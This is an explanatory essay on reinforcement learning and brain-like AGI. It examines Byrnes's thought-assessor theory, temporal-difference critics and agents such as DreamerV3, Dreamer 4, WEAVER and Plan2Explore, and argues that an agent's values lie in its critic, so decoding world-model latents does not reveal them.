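# Value stored in learned critics rather than in world-model latents

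## World models, latents and evaluators: the separation in question

A learning agent, whether an animal or a computer program, has to learn what its surroundings are like and what will happen next, and also which possible outcomes are worth having. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, often gives these jobs to separate components, with one learning to represent and predict and another learning to score how good things are. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think the brain divides the work similarly, with knowledge mostly in the cortex and evaluation mostly in deeper structures such as the striatum.

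Engineers may one day use the brain's principles to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and solve problems across as wide a range of fields as a competent person. Anyone who wants to know such a machine's goals will then have to look in the right component. No such machine exists, so the evidence comes from animals, people and today's reinforcement-learning agents.

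### The parts, and the thought of a cake

A person outside a bakery needs a *world model* to think of eating a cake. This is the learned part of an agent that represents its situation and predicts what comes next. Hers includes the knowledge that the shop sells cakes, that they are soft, and that cutting one leaves crumbs. A world model learns mainly by predicting sensory input and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. The predictions are checked against the input that arrives, so this learning doesn't require anyone to judge whether cake is good.

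The world model represents the cake in a *latent*, an internal variable or list (vector) of variables that no sensor measures directly. The eye detects patterns of light, and the model infers the cake from them. In a program a latent is a list of numbers, and in a brain the counterpart would be a pattern of activity across many neurons. A *decoder* is the part of the world model that turns a latent into predicted observations. *Generation* means running the model in that direction, for example from the latent to an image, to see what the latent encodes. An engineer can look at the image a program generates, and the closest equivalent in a person is imagining the cake.

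Nothing described so far makes the person at the bakery want the cake. *Reward* signals how good the present moment is, and for this person it arrives, roughly, when sugar and fat reach the tongue. *Value* is the learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, so the bakery door can have a high value even though the door itself gives no reward. The network that a reinforcement-learning agent trains to output value is its *critic*. The *actor* is the part that chooses actions. If going in leads to situations that the critic rates highly, training makes the actor more likely to go in. The critic learns from the *temporal-difference error*, which is reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. A cake that turns out better than expected gives a positive error, which raises the critic's estimate.

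*Evaluator* is the broader term, covering any learned component, in a brain or a machine, that takes latents as input and outputs an evaluation.

### Where these parts might sit in a brain

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is the usual candidate for most of the world model. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part just above the eye sockets. The striatum lies beneath the cortex and receives axons from nearly all of it, but sends none directly back. Its output travels through the pallidum and neighbouring nuclei to the thalamus, a relay station, and then to the cortex, completing a loop. The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, receives sensory signals from the cortex and thalamus and exchanges signals with the orbitofrontal cortex. It also projects to the striatum, and to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control hormones, heart rate and reflexes. The relevant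 dopamine neurons are in the midbrain. They receive input from areas including the striatum, hypothalamus and brainstem, and release dopamine most densely in the striatum and more thinly in the amygdala and cortex. Many of them fire in a pattern close to the temporal-difference error. Because the orbitofrontal cortex also projects to the striatum, when both are active during a choice it is hard to tell which computes the value and which only receives it or supplies inputs to the computation.

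### Byrnes's architecture

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has worked out a version of the separation for brain-like AGI. He first published it as a series of online essays between January and May 2022, according to his list of writings, *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, and revised it in July 2024 and January 2026. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the latest revision, describes the human brain as running a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning by an agent with a world model).

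Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch. The *learning subsystem*, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless noise at the start of life and improves with experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs inborn reactions and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

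This division creates an interface problem, because genes can wire up a response to sugar on the tongue but not to the thought of a bakery. A newborn's cortex has no bakery latent, and nobody could specify in advance which neurons will form one. To solve this, Byrnes proposes learned evaluators called *thought assessors*, each of which learns to predict one innate signal, such as reward, sweetness or pain, from the current thought. An essay on his theory in the magazine Asterisk puts their number at perhaps hundreds to thousands and locates them mainly in the extended striatum, a group of structures in which Byrnes includes part of the amygdala. One assessor predicts *valence*, his word for the brain's single signal of how good or bad the current thought is, while others predict goosebumps or crying.

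Byrnes also uses cake as his running example, in his case a slice of Swedish princess cake. The *thought generator*, roughly the cortex, produces the thought "I am going to eat that cake". In reinforcement learning terms, it combines the world model and the actor but excludes the critic. The thought assessors read the latents active in the thought and produce a sort of scorecard: sweetness soon, salivation, good valence. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about hunger, pain or nausea and issues the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and begins to control behaviour, but if it is low, the cortex drops the thought and another replaces it.

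Often the steering subsystem simply passes along the valence assessor's guess. In that case learned weights determine whether the thought survives, even though the signal runs through innate circuitry. At other times the innate circuits override the guess. For example, a person who feels nauseous might think about ordering a cake for next week. One assessor predicts that the thought will lead to eating, and the innate circuits lower the value of any such thought while the nausea lasts. She knows what the cake is and that she will be glad of it in a week, but ordering it still feels faintly disgusting. She may well order it anyway if the valence assessor's guess is strong enough. This example is invented and proves nothing about brains, but it illustrates the proposal that the value assigned to a cake can change while the concept of cake stays the same.

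Byrnes says that before his first bite of the cake, he would have said it would be delicious, and believed it. His thought assessors nevertheless predicted only a mild reaction. When he tasted the cake, the innate reaction was intense, and the assessors adjusted. On this account, a person's world model can contain the opinion that something is good before her evaluators have learned it.

Byrnes offers most of this as his own view and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree on it. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It cites some support, including a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Evolution seems to have put a lot of special-purpose machinery there, which is roughly what a rich steering subsystem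 would need. But that finding concerns the distinction between innate and learned. The separation of knowledge from value depends on a distinction between cortex and striatum, which the finding doesn't address because Byrnes counts both as learning structures.

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is in dispute. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably reject it, because they think evolution gave the cortex much of its structure. If they are right, the separation could still hold, since a cortex with inborn structure can also pass its latents to a separate evaluator. But the interface argument would be somewhat weaker, because innate circuits could read an inborn concept directly, without a learned translator.

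### "Get out of debt"

Byrnes put the separation most bluntly in an online exchange about *A Thousand Brains*, a book by the neuroscience writer and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins. He took the thought "I really want to get out of debt" as his example. He wrote that the meaning of "get out of debt", including its relations and associations, is stored in synapses in the neocortex, while the fact that the person wants it is stored in synapses in the basal ganglia, specifically the striatum. He called the two aspects anatomically distinct but very closely interconnected. The exchange dates from around spring 2021, since Byrnes lists his review of the book under March 2021 and an essay on dopamine, which he wrote a couple of months after the exchange, under June.

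Byrnes was answering a reader who doubted that motivation and knowledge need separate modules. The reader argued that the cortex might need some outside signal of good and bad to get started, and then learn to do its own evaluating. Byrnes replied that a learning algorithm that starts from nothing cannot tell that making friends is good and being eaten by lions is bad, rather than the reverse, so something outside it must supply that information. This seems right, but it is an argument about reward. It does not follow that the learned estimates of value built on reward must also sit outside the cortex, and on that point Byrnes gave his opinion but no proof. Once a reward signal reaches cortical synapses, they could in principle learn value too, and only experiments can show whether they do.

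There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the anatomy in a five-year-old remark. Byrnes later said he was still somewhat confused when he wrote it, and in 2024 he deleted a passage about dopamine and the loops between cortex and basal ganglia from his series because most of it was wrong. But the 2026 revision of the series keeps the core idea that the learned guess at valence is in the striatum and the steering subsystem can overrule it.

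### Stored and carried

Much of the disagreement about the evidence turns on a distinction that is easy to miss. A component *stores* value if the learned weights that compute value lie in it. It *carries* value if its activity correlates with value, whatever the reason. ("Weights" here means the adjustable numbers of an artificial network, or the strengths of synapses in a brain.)

Suppose that a very simple world model represents a cake with two numbers, *z*₁ for the amount of cream and *z*₂ for the number of candles, and that a critic computes

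*V* = 0.8 *z*₁ + 0 *z*₂.

The candles contribute nothing to the value. But cakes with candles tend to be cream cakes, so a researcher who records *z*₂ at a hundred parties will find that it rises and falls with *V*. Both latents carry value, but the critic's weight of 0.8 on cream stores it. Suppose the agent then gets bad food poisoning, and the weight on cream drops to −0.5. The same cake still gives the same *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the decoder draws the same picture. Only one number in the critic has changed, but this reverses the sign of every correlation the researcher recorded.

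Recordings from a living brain are ambiguous in the same way, and more so. Neurons in a patch of cortex may fire in step with value because they feed the evaluator, because the evaluator's output reaches them through the loop described above, or because attention and arousal rise whenever something good is near. Switching the patch off only partly resolves the ambiguity. If choices then become much worse, the patch was necessary, but it may have been necessary only for transmitting value signals, not for storing value.

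A better test is to ask which weights would have to change if reward changed but the facts of the world did not. When the person at the bakery stops liking cake, the cake hasn't changed, so a world model that holds only knowledge of cakes has nothing to relearn. If blocking plasticity in one brain structure prevents this change in preference, but she can still recognise cakes and predict what they do, that structure is a good candidate for where value is stored.

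This test doesn't settle how to treat beliefs about one's own preferences. A person's world model can learn "I like cake" in the same way it learns that her sister likes cake. Byrnes's first-bite example suggests that such a belief can exist without much effect on the evaluators. But if the belief directly steers choices in some animal or machine, then the world model stores some of the value. The separation could therefore be partial, and we probably shouldn't expect it to be perfectly clean in a brain.

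### Three claims

The thesis under examination comes to this:

1. Value lies outside the latents. The learned weights that turn a represented situation into an evaluation belong to an evaluator and not to the world model.
2. Generation therefore cannot show value. Decoding the cake latent gives a cake, and the picture is the same for an agent that loves cake and for one that has sworn off it.
3. An inspector who wants to know what an agent values must examine the evaluator.

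The claims depend on one another, but less tightly than the word "therefore" suggests. The second requires the first, and also a decoder that learned only to reproduce observations. A world model that learned to predict its own reward would reveal something about reward. The third could fail even if the other two held, for instance if studying the agent's behaviour revealed its values with less effort than studying its internals. Part of the third claim's appeal is that a critic that outputs a single number is much easier to monitor than a large world model, although the weights behind that number may be no easier to interpret. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* warns that the world model of a brain-like AGI might have millions of entries, any of which could take careful study, and that they would keep changing as the system ran.

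The first claim is a testable hypothesis about brains but a design choice for machines. A programmer can stop the critic's errors from changing the world model's weights or let them through, in which case reward shapes the latents from the start of training. Byrnes's design is less strict about this separation than the "get out of debt" remark suggests. His thought generator contains both the world model and the actor, which learns from valence which thoughts to produce. By his account, then, some of what an agent has learned about good and bad is also stored in the cortex, as habits of thought such as thinking about cake.

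## How a critic learns to value latents it did not make

A critic receives a list of numbers with no labels to show which entry stands for cake, which stands for candles, or whether either is good. It only has to learn which entries tend to come before reward, and a short rule is enough for that.

### The temporal-difference rule

Call the latent for the current situation *s*, the latent for the next situation *s*′, and the reward on the step between them *r*. The critic outputs *V*(*s*). Textbook reinforcement learning defines the correct value as the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

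*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Everything after the first reward equals γ times the same sum begun one step later, so correct values satisfy

*V*(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)].

An untrained critic violates this equation almost everywhere. The violation on a single step is the temporal-difference error:

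δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

The first two terms together are a better-informed estimate than the third, because they include a reward that has actually arrived. The rule therefore shifts *V*(*s*) towards them. In a linear critic the value is a weighted sum of the latent's entries, *V*(*s*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and each weight changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = αδ*x*ᵢ,

where the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. An entry at zero took no part in the estimate, so its weight stays where it was. Critics in current AI systems have several layers, and gradient descent (the standard way to train a network, by small steps that reduce its error) divides the correction among them.

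The world model learns from its own prediction errors, but gradient descent could also use the critic's error δ to change the weights that produce the latents. In the linear case, the push on entry *x*ᵢ is proportional to δ*w*ᵢ, so a disappointing cake would weaken the latent that represents cake. Programmers can prevent this with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat the latents as fixed numbers while computing the critic's correction.

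### Three meals

Suppose the latent has a single entry, "cake", which is 1 when the agent has a cake in front of it. The critic's weight on cake starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each meal ends the episode, so there is no next situation to value and the error is the reward minus the current weight. The first two cakes are good, and the third makes the agent ill.

| Meal | Reward | Value before | Error δ | Weight after |
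|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.75 | −1.75 | −0.125 |

The second meal changes the critic's value less than the first because the critic already predicted part of the reward. The third meal, a single bad cake, produces the largest error and turns the value from positive to negative. The value changes this fast because the learning rate of 0.5 is very high. The cake entry is 1 at all three meals, so the decoder would draw the same cake each time.

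The next situation matters once the agent has to walk to its meal. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, on the third visit, the agent enters through the bakery door, which has its own entry. The door gives no reward but leads to a cake that the critic still values at 0.75. The error at the door is 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0 = 0.675, and the door's weight rises from 0 to about 0.34. Then the agent eats the bad cake. The critic now gives cake a slightly negative value and the door a positive one, even though the world model may correctly predict that the door leads to the cake. The error at the door doesn't turn negative until the next visit, when it lowers the door's weight to about 0.11. An agent that plans can avoid some of this lag by running its world model forward from the door to the cake and applying the critic there.

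The critic is also limited by what the latents distinguish. If the world model has no entry for "spoiled", the critic gets the same input for good and bad cakes, and the best it can do is average their values. If there is such an entry and the critic is trained on enough cakes of both kinds, the same rule will settle near a weight of 1 on cake and −2 on spoiled, so that a fresh cake is worth 1 and a spoiled one −1. Byrnes similarly says that a person can like or dislike only what she has a concept for. She might find some unfamiliar pattern rewarding if she came across it, but until then she can't want it or plan to bring it about.

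### Learning from innate signals

Each of Byrnes's thought assessors uses supervised learning to predict its innate signal a fraction of a second ahead (0.3 seconds in his example). When the signal arrives, any prediction error is used to correct the assessor.

That seems far too short for a cake half an hour away. Byrnes explains the longer reach with a feedback loop. Whenever the steering subsystem accepts an assessor's guess, it also sends that guess back as the training signal. While the thought stays the same, the guess matches its target and the assessor doesn't change. An override, such as the one that sugar on the tongue triggers, supplies a different target and corrects the assessor. After many overrides, the assessor learns to predict the one that usually follows a given thought. If the thought changes between overrides, the newer guess corrects the older one, much as *V*(*s*′)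 corrects *V*(*s*) in the bakery.

Byrnes's loop resembles temporal-difference learning but uses a different target. The textbook rule adds reward to the next estimate, while his loop uses the innate signal when there is one and the next guess otherwise. His valence assessor therefore predicts the next ground truth, whenever it comes, rather than the sum of all future rewards. This makes no difference for the three meals, because each has one reward and then stops, but it would for a stubbed toe. Byrnes doesn't regard a toe that hurts for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, which fits switching between targets better than summing rewards. This evidence is weak, as he more or less admits, because a reward that itself depends on value would let either scheme imitate the other. He suspects that the brain does neither exactly.

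To illustrate the override, Byrnes uses a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who got over his fear of heights as a schoolboy by standing on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear suddenly went away, after perhaps a quarter of an hour. In Byrnes's interpretation, the boy's assessors kept predicting danger until the brainstem overrode them because nothing was happening. The override created an error, which retrained the assessors. Presumably the boy's knowledge of the ladder's height didn't change. Byrnes calls the interpretation speculative, and the story would fit other theories of fear too.

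### Which thought gets the credit

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the choice of which weights to correct *credit assignment*. In the linear rule, the factor *x*ᵢ determines this choice, because only the weights of active entries change. Byrnes proposes that, as a first approximation, the brain also assigns credit to the thought that is active when the error arrives. He likes the writer Kaj Sotala's image of a fine brush painting positive valence onto the concept of the cake, with other colours for other visceral reactions. The image is a little misleading, since by Byrnes's own account credit assignment changes the assessor's connections and not the concept.

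This procedure can easily credit the wrong thing. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she was in love, and learned later that evening that she was getting the flu.

A world model with latents for whole plans can also spare the critic most of the learning needed to move value back step by step. Byrnes imagines feeling cold, deciding to put on a sweater, and going upstairs to get it. The idea of the sweater stays active from the decision until he is warm, so credit can pass from the warmth to the idea in one step. In the bakery example, by contrast, value had to move back from the cake to the door, and it would need further visits to reach the street.

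Byrnes qualifies the basic rule in several ways. First, an assessor can credit only the latents that reach it. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't readily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for nausea may receive taste signals from the insular cortex but no sights or sounds, and that the assessor for freezing may receive sights and sounds but no tastes. Restricting the inputs would speed up learning by ruling out unlikely causes.

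The timing of learning also matters. If a man is thinking about last night's television when somebody punches him in the back, his attention has to shift to the punch before the assessors learn from it. Otherwise, he will expect back pain whenever he thinks of the programme. Byrnes believes that the brain mostly gets this order right. Nausea needs a different solution because a toxin can take hours to act, yet animals do become averse to what they tasted a few hours before. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, which he describes as finding that taste neurons in the insular cortex enter a special molecular state for several hours after they fire. He proposes that the brain assigns credit for the nausea to the neurons in that state, whatever the animal is thinking when it gets sick.

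His remaining qualification is that the first good predictor keeps the credit, which psychologists call *blocking*. The linear rule already produces this effect. Suppose the agent has eaten so many good cakes that the weight on cake is 1, and only then meets cakes with candles. The critic predicts the reward correctly, so the error is zero and the weight on candles stays at 0. If the very first cake had come with candles, both entries would have been active when the error of 1 arrived. Each weight would have risen by 0.5, and learning would have stopped because the two together predicted the reward. Both critics give a cake with candles a value of 1, but the first values a plain cake at 1 and candles alone at 0, while the second values each at 0.5. This difference comes only from the order in which the agent met the cakes.

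Byrnes's first bite of cake was a case of believing that something is good before the evaluators have learned it. Cocaine is a starker example, because he has never taken it. He is sure from his reading that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it hardly motivates him. He infers that credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience and only weakly to hearsay, and he points out that people get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. He concludes that a brain-like AGI would judge plans by its assessors' scores rather than by the reward it expects. The assessors could give a plan a low score even when the world model correctly predicts a high reward.

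### The same design in working agents

Byrnes's 2022 post *intro to brain like agi safety series just finished* argues that the safety-relevant aspects of brain-like AGI would have much in common with model-based reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic that has several value outputs. Agents of roughly that type exist, and they show that a critic can learn from latents produced by other training. They differ in how strictly they separate the critic's training from the training that produces the latents.

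All of the agents described here train the critic on an extended version of the temporal-difference target, the *λ-return*:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) + λ*G*ₜ₊₁]

With λ = 0, this is the one-step target from the bakery example. As λ approaches 1, the target relies on more steps of reward before it uses the critic's own estimate.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 trains all its parts concurrently. An encoder turns the sensory input into a representation *z*, and a recurrent network keeps a state *h* that carries information from one moment to the next. Together, *h* and *z* form the latent. The decoder reconstructs the sensory input from this latent, and the critic and the actor use the same latent.

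Training the world model reduces three losses, or measures of error. The prediction loss covers the reconstructed input, the reward, and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss trains the recurrent part to predict the next *z* before the input arrives, and the representation loss, weighted a tenth as heavily, makes *z* easier to predict. The critic has separate parameters and a separate loss. It outputs a probability distribution over possible returns, because returns can cluster around several different amounts, and *V* is the average of that distribution. Hafner and colleagues start the critic's output weights at zero because random initial weights could make it predict large rewards, which would delay learning.

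The critic in DreamerV3 learns mostly from imagined experience, with a smaller share of its training using recorded experience. Starting from remembered situations, the world model and the actor generate sequences of latents, a reward predictor estimates their rewards, and the critic learns from those estimates without needing images. Although the critic is separate from the world model, the reward predictor is part of it, so the latents have to be useful for predicting reward as well as for reconstructing images.

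Dreamer 4 goes further by freezing the world model before reinforcement learning begins. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the model to predict video from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. They then added *agent tokens*, extra entries in the transformer's input sequence that encode which of 20 tasks to pursue. Small networks called heads use the transformer's output at these tokens to predict actions and rewards. In the last phase, the researchers added a value head and trained the agent in imagined play, updating only the policy head (the actor) and the value head while the transformer stayed frozen.

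Agent tokens can attend to everything in the sequence, including the images and actions, but no other token can attend to them, so the task can influence the predicted video only through the agent's actions. But the value head's estimate depends directly on the task, so the same scene in front of a tree can have a different value for each of the 20 tasks. Half of the training data came from sequences in which players accomplished one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues left these sequences out of the video-prediction loss because the model might otherwise generate overly optimistic futures.

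The agent succeeded more often and worked faster after training in the frozen phase. The final version got an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced human player usually takes about 20 minutes to get a diamond, so 0.7% is low, but no earlier agent had got one by learning from recorded play alone. The improvement over the version before imagined practice is good evidence that an agent can learn to choose better while its world model stays unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the world model holds no evaluation, because the losses for reward and action had already trained the transformer before the freeze, including the computation at the agent tokens that the value head reads. Hafner and colleagues say that training the whole transformer in the last phase brings a small further gain but takes more compute.

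WEAVER, a robot world model, has a critic that learns from latents made for a very different purpose. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its image encoder from Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. The encoder was trained to compress images, long before it was used to judge robot tasks such as putting a towel in a basket. A reward head and a critic, each made of a pooling layer and a small network, take the resulting latents and the text instruction as input. Neither needs the decoder, which saves time compared with generating images and having a separate vision-language model judge them.

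WEAVER can use its critic while the robot is working. The robot's existing policy proposes four short sequences of movements, and the world model predicts the latents that would follow each. The two heads then compute each sequence's *advantage*, which is the predicted rewards plus the critic's value for the last predicted latent, minus its value for the present one. This is a multi-step temporal-difference error, used here to choose an action. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest advantage. On five real manipulation tasks, this raised average success by about 14% over the policy alone. So the value estimates contain useful information about outcomes, although Jain and colleagues list noisy reward labels as a limitation.

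### Where the agents differ from the brain proposal

The largest difference is probably when the evaluator acts. Byrnes's assessors score each thought as it occurs, and a low score removes the thought. DreamerV3's critic contributes only during training. Once trained, the agent samples actions from its actor without lookahead, so deleting the critic would not change its behavior. WEAVER's planning is closer to Byrnes's proposal about the brain in this respect, because its critic helps decide every choice among candidates.

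The source of the reward also differs. In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits supply the ground truth, while the Dreamer agents get their reward during imagined practice from a learned predictor. WEAVER's reward head learned from the ratings of Robometer, a neural network that judges from video how far a task has progressed. WEAVER's critic is thus trained on the output of another learned evaluator, and a mistake in Robometer's ratings can end up in the critic's weights without any error signal to reveal it.

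Imagined practice also gives hearsay more influence over the critic. If the reward predictor scores a situation highly, the critic can learn to value it from imagination alone, even if the agent has never been in it. A Dreamer agent in Byrnes's position might well come to value cocaine if its reward predictor extrapolated correctly from other experiences. Byrnes's claim that knowledge of future reward has little effect on the evaluator therefore applies to one way of training evaluators, and a designer could choose another.

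Byrnes also wants many evaluators, whereas DreamerV3 has one. With separate value outputs for, say, curiosity and altruism, innate circuits or a programmer could change how much each counts and so alter the agent's preferences immediately, without retraining. He notes that any actor-critic agent could have such outputs. Dreamer 4 partly does this with its values for different tasks, but they measure how well each task is going, and no fixed circuit combines them into a single judgement.

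Finally, no brain has a phase in which the world model stops learning and only the evaluator continues. A person's concept of cake keeps changing as she learns to bake or reads about nutrition, but the connections that give it value were fitted to an earlier version. DreamerV3 has the same problem because it trains all its parts at the same time, and it deals with this by continually retraining the critic on fresh latents. Dreamer 4 avoids the problem by freezing its world model, so it demonstrates the mechanism more clearly but is a less realistic model of a brain.

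## Why generating from a latent does not show its value

Dreamer 4's transformer stays frozen in the last phase of training, so decoding the same latent at the start and end of that phase would produce the same Minecraft frame. Yet the value head's estimate for that latent would have changed from an untrained guess to something that guides the policy. Hafner and colleagues decode imagined sequences from this phase, and the frames show that the model has learned to simulate breaking blocks and using crafting tables. These frames are good evidence about the world model but not about the value head, which takes no part in generating them.

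### The argument, premise by premise

Call the latent *z*, the decoder's weights θ and the critic's weights *w*. The decoder produces an image

*x̂* = *D*(*z*; θ),

and the critic produces a value

*V* = *C*(*z*; *w*).

The image depends only on the latent *z* and the decoder's weights θ, while the value depends on *z* and the critic's weights *w*. Since θ and *w* are separate sets of numbers, an engineer can change *w* without changing *z* or θ. This can change the value of every latent, but it doesn't change any image. So no rule for computing values from images alone can be right for every critic, because the rule gives one value for each image while the correct value varies with *w*.

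The argument has two limits. An engineer can always edit *w* alone by hand, but in some designs ordinary learning lets the critic's errors reshape the latents too, so the images may change along with the values. The argument also covers only plain generation, from a latent to an observation. If an engineer searches for the image that the critic rates highest, the critic's weights help determine the image, so the image can show something about those weights.

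Some agents have no decoder. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists the decoder as an optional part with two uses. Its reconstruction errors help train the encoder and the dynamics, and it lets people look at the imagined sequences. MuZero, a program that reached superhuman performance in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, predicts reward, value and policy from its latents without reconstructing observations.

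Researchers can also add a decoder afterwards. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) examines JEPA-type world models, which predict latents instead of images and so have no decoder of their own. To see whether the latents captured enough spatial and semantic information, the researchers froze them and trained a small decoder to reconstruct the original pixels. Its reconstructions of a held-out frame became more accurate as it trained. The latents didn't change, so a critic attached to them would have given the same values for the early, blurry reconstructions as for the later, sharper ones. Generation is useful here because an inspector needs to know what a latent represents before she can learn much from the critic's response to it.

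### Two agents with one world model

Suppose that two agents have identical world models, in which *z*₁ again represents the amount of cream in a cake, but one agent's critic computes *V* = 0.8 *z*₁ and the other's computes *V* = −0.8 *z*₁. Shown the same cake, they form the same latent, generate the same image, and make the same predictions. If *z*₁ = 1, the first agent values the cake at 0.8 and the second values it at −0.8. Someone with full access to both world models, but not to the critics, could only guess which agent is which, even with a better decoder.

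In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) built something close to this pair. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any task reward. It seeks out situations in which five small networks predict different outcomes, since disagreement suggests that the world model can still improve there. The researchers supply a reward function only after exploration. They use it to label the stored experience, train a reward predictor on the labels, and train a new actor and critic on trajectories generated by the world model.

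For a simulated cheetah, the tasks included running forward and running backward. The forward reward is the forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, kept between 0 and 1, and the backward reward uses backward speed in the same way. A cheetah running forward at 5 metres per second earns 0.5 on the forward task and 0 on the backward task. Accurate critics would mostly rank forward and backward running in opposite orders, although the two rewards aren't exact opposites because neither goes below zero. Exploration ended before either reward was available, so the image the world model generates from a given latent can't depend on which critic the engineers attach. Plan2Explore performed well on all four cheetah tasks, running and flipping in each direction, without further practice in the environment.

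The gaps in a world model can still hint at what the agent used to pursue. In the same experiment, Sekar and colleagues also tested an earlier Dreamer agent that had collected its data while learning to run forward. It did no better on the other three tasks than an agent that had explored at random, presumably because its world model had been trained on too little data about those movements. But such gaps depend on where the data came from. Plan2Explore's model would contain no such hint about either critic, and a model trained on recordings of human players would have gaps that reflect the players' goals.

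### Directions the decoder does not render

In the two-agent case, the inspector had the whole latent but not the critic. She could instead know every weight in the critic but see only an image that leaves out part of what the critic responds to.

Take a latent with two entries. The decoder's output changes only with *z*₁, so its sensitivity points in the direction (1, 0). The critic computes

*V* = 0.6 *z*₁ + 0.8 *z*₂.

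The latents (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce the same image, but their values are 1.4 and −0.2. The squares of the critic's two weights are 0.36 and 0.64, so 36% of its squared sensitivity lies in the direction that the decoder renders, and 64% lies in a direction that does not affect the image.

World models benefit from keeping information that a single image can't show. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, gives the example of friction, which a model can't see directly but can infer from how things move. A model also has to remember an instruction that appears once and then disappears from the screen. Predicting the next height of even a simple wave takes two numbers, and an image shows only one, the current height. Vakalis concludes that reconstruction quality doesn't show whether a latent contains what a task requires.

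Byrnes gives an example from people that seems similar. His assessors score thoughts, which always attend to some aspects of a situation and ignore others. Suppose a prize-winner can choose between five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five plates that are just OK. Byrnes suspects some people would take the fifteen plates over the five lovely ones because the extras are free, but would take the five OK plates over the fifteen because the mixed set looks worse on average. A picture of the fifteen plates would be much the same in both comparisons, although the thought about them is different. As Byrnes says, nobody has run this exact experiment, so the example only illustrates the idea.

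### How much of a reward head is visible

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) measured hidden sensitivity in a trained network. Its world model learned LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad, from 872 episodes flown by humans. The latent has 272 entries, while an observation has only eight, which describe the craft's motion and whether each leg is touching the ground. Generating from the latent therefore produces eight numbers instead of a picture, but the same question arises.

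The researchers start from a particular latent and calculate how a small change in it would affect the current observation and the 24 that follow. Directions that affect these observations make up the *observable subspace*. Directions at right angles to it affect none of them. The researchers then calculate the reward gradient **r**, the direction in which the reward head's output is most sensitive. Their Reward Observability Fraction is

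ROF = ‖*P***r**‖² / ‖**r**‖²,

where *P* keeps only the part of **r** that lies in the observable subspace. With the two-entry latent above, and the critic in place of the reward head, *P***r** would be (0.6, 0) and the fraction would be 0.36.

Their theorem makes "observable" precise when the model is approximated as linear with random noise. The 25 observations carry *Fisher information* about every direction in the observable subspace and none about the directions at right angles to it. Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the observations depend on an unknown quantity. If it is zero along a direction, moving the latent that way doesn't change the probability of any observation. An observer could still learn something about a hidden direction indirectly if it tends to vary with a visible one, as candles do with cream.

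Late in training, the observable fraction of the squared sensitivity was about 0.20 and 0.22 in two ordinary runs, and about 0.28 in two runs whose reward head received only the 16 latent entries that incoming observations correct directly. So about 72% to 80% of the squared sensitivity lay in directions that 25 observations would not reveal. Since the theorem is exact only for the linear approximation, Smolyanskiy and Shock also tested the full network. They nudged latents by matched amounts along hidden and observable directions and ran the model forward for 25 steps. The typical response to a nudge along a hidden direction was only 1.2% to 1.9% of the response to a nudge along an observable one.

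These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because the fraction depends on how the latent is scaled. In the two-entry example, doubling every value of *z*₁ and halving the weights that multiply it would leave the network's output exactly the same, but the visible share would fall from 36% to about 12%. Smolyanskiy and Shock correct for this by measuring each direction relative to how much the latents vary along it. The corrected fraction was between 0.85 and 0.93 in all 22 LunarLander runs they recomputed. Most of the hidden sensitivity was to directions along which the latents hardly vary.

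The two-entry example can also reproduce this. If *z*₂ varies independently of *z*₁ and has a quarter of its standard deviation, then *z*₁ accounts for 90% of the variance in value despite having only 36% of the squared sensitivity. The hidden directions might matter more in an unfamiliar situation that pushed the latent along them, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

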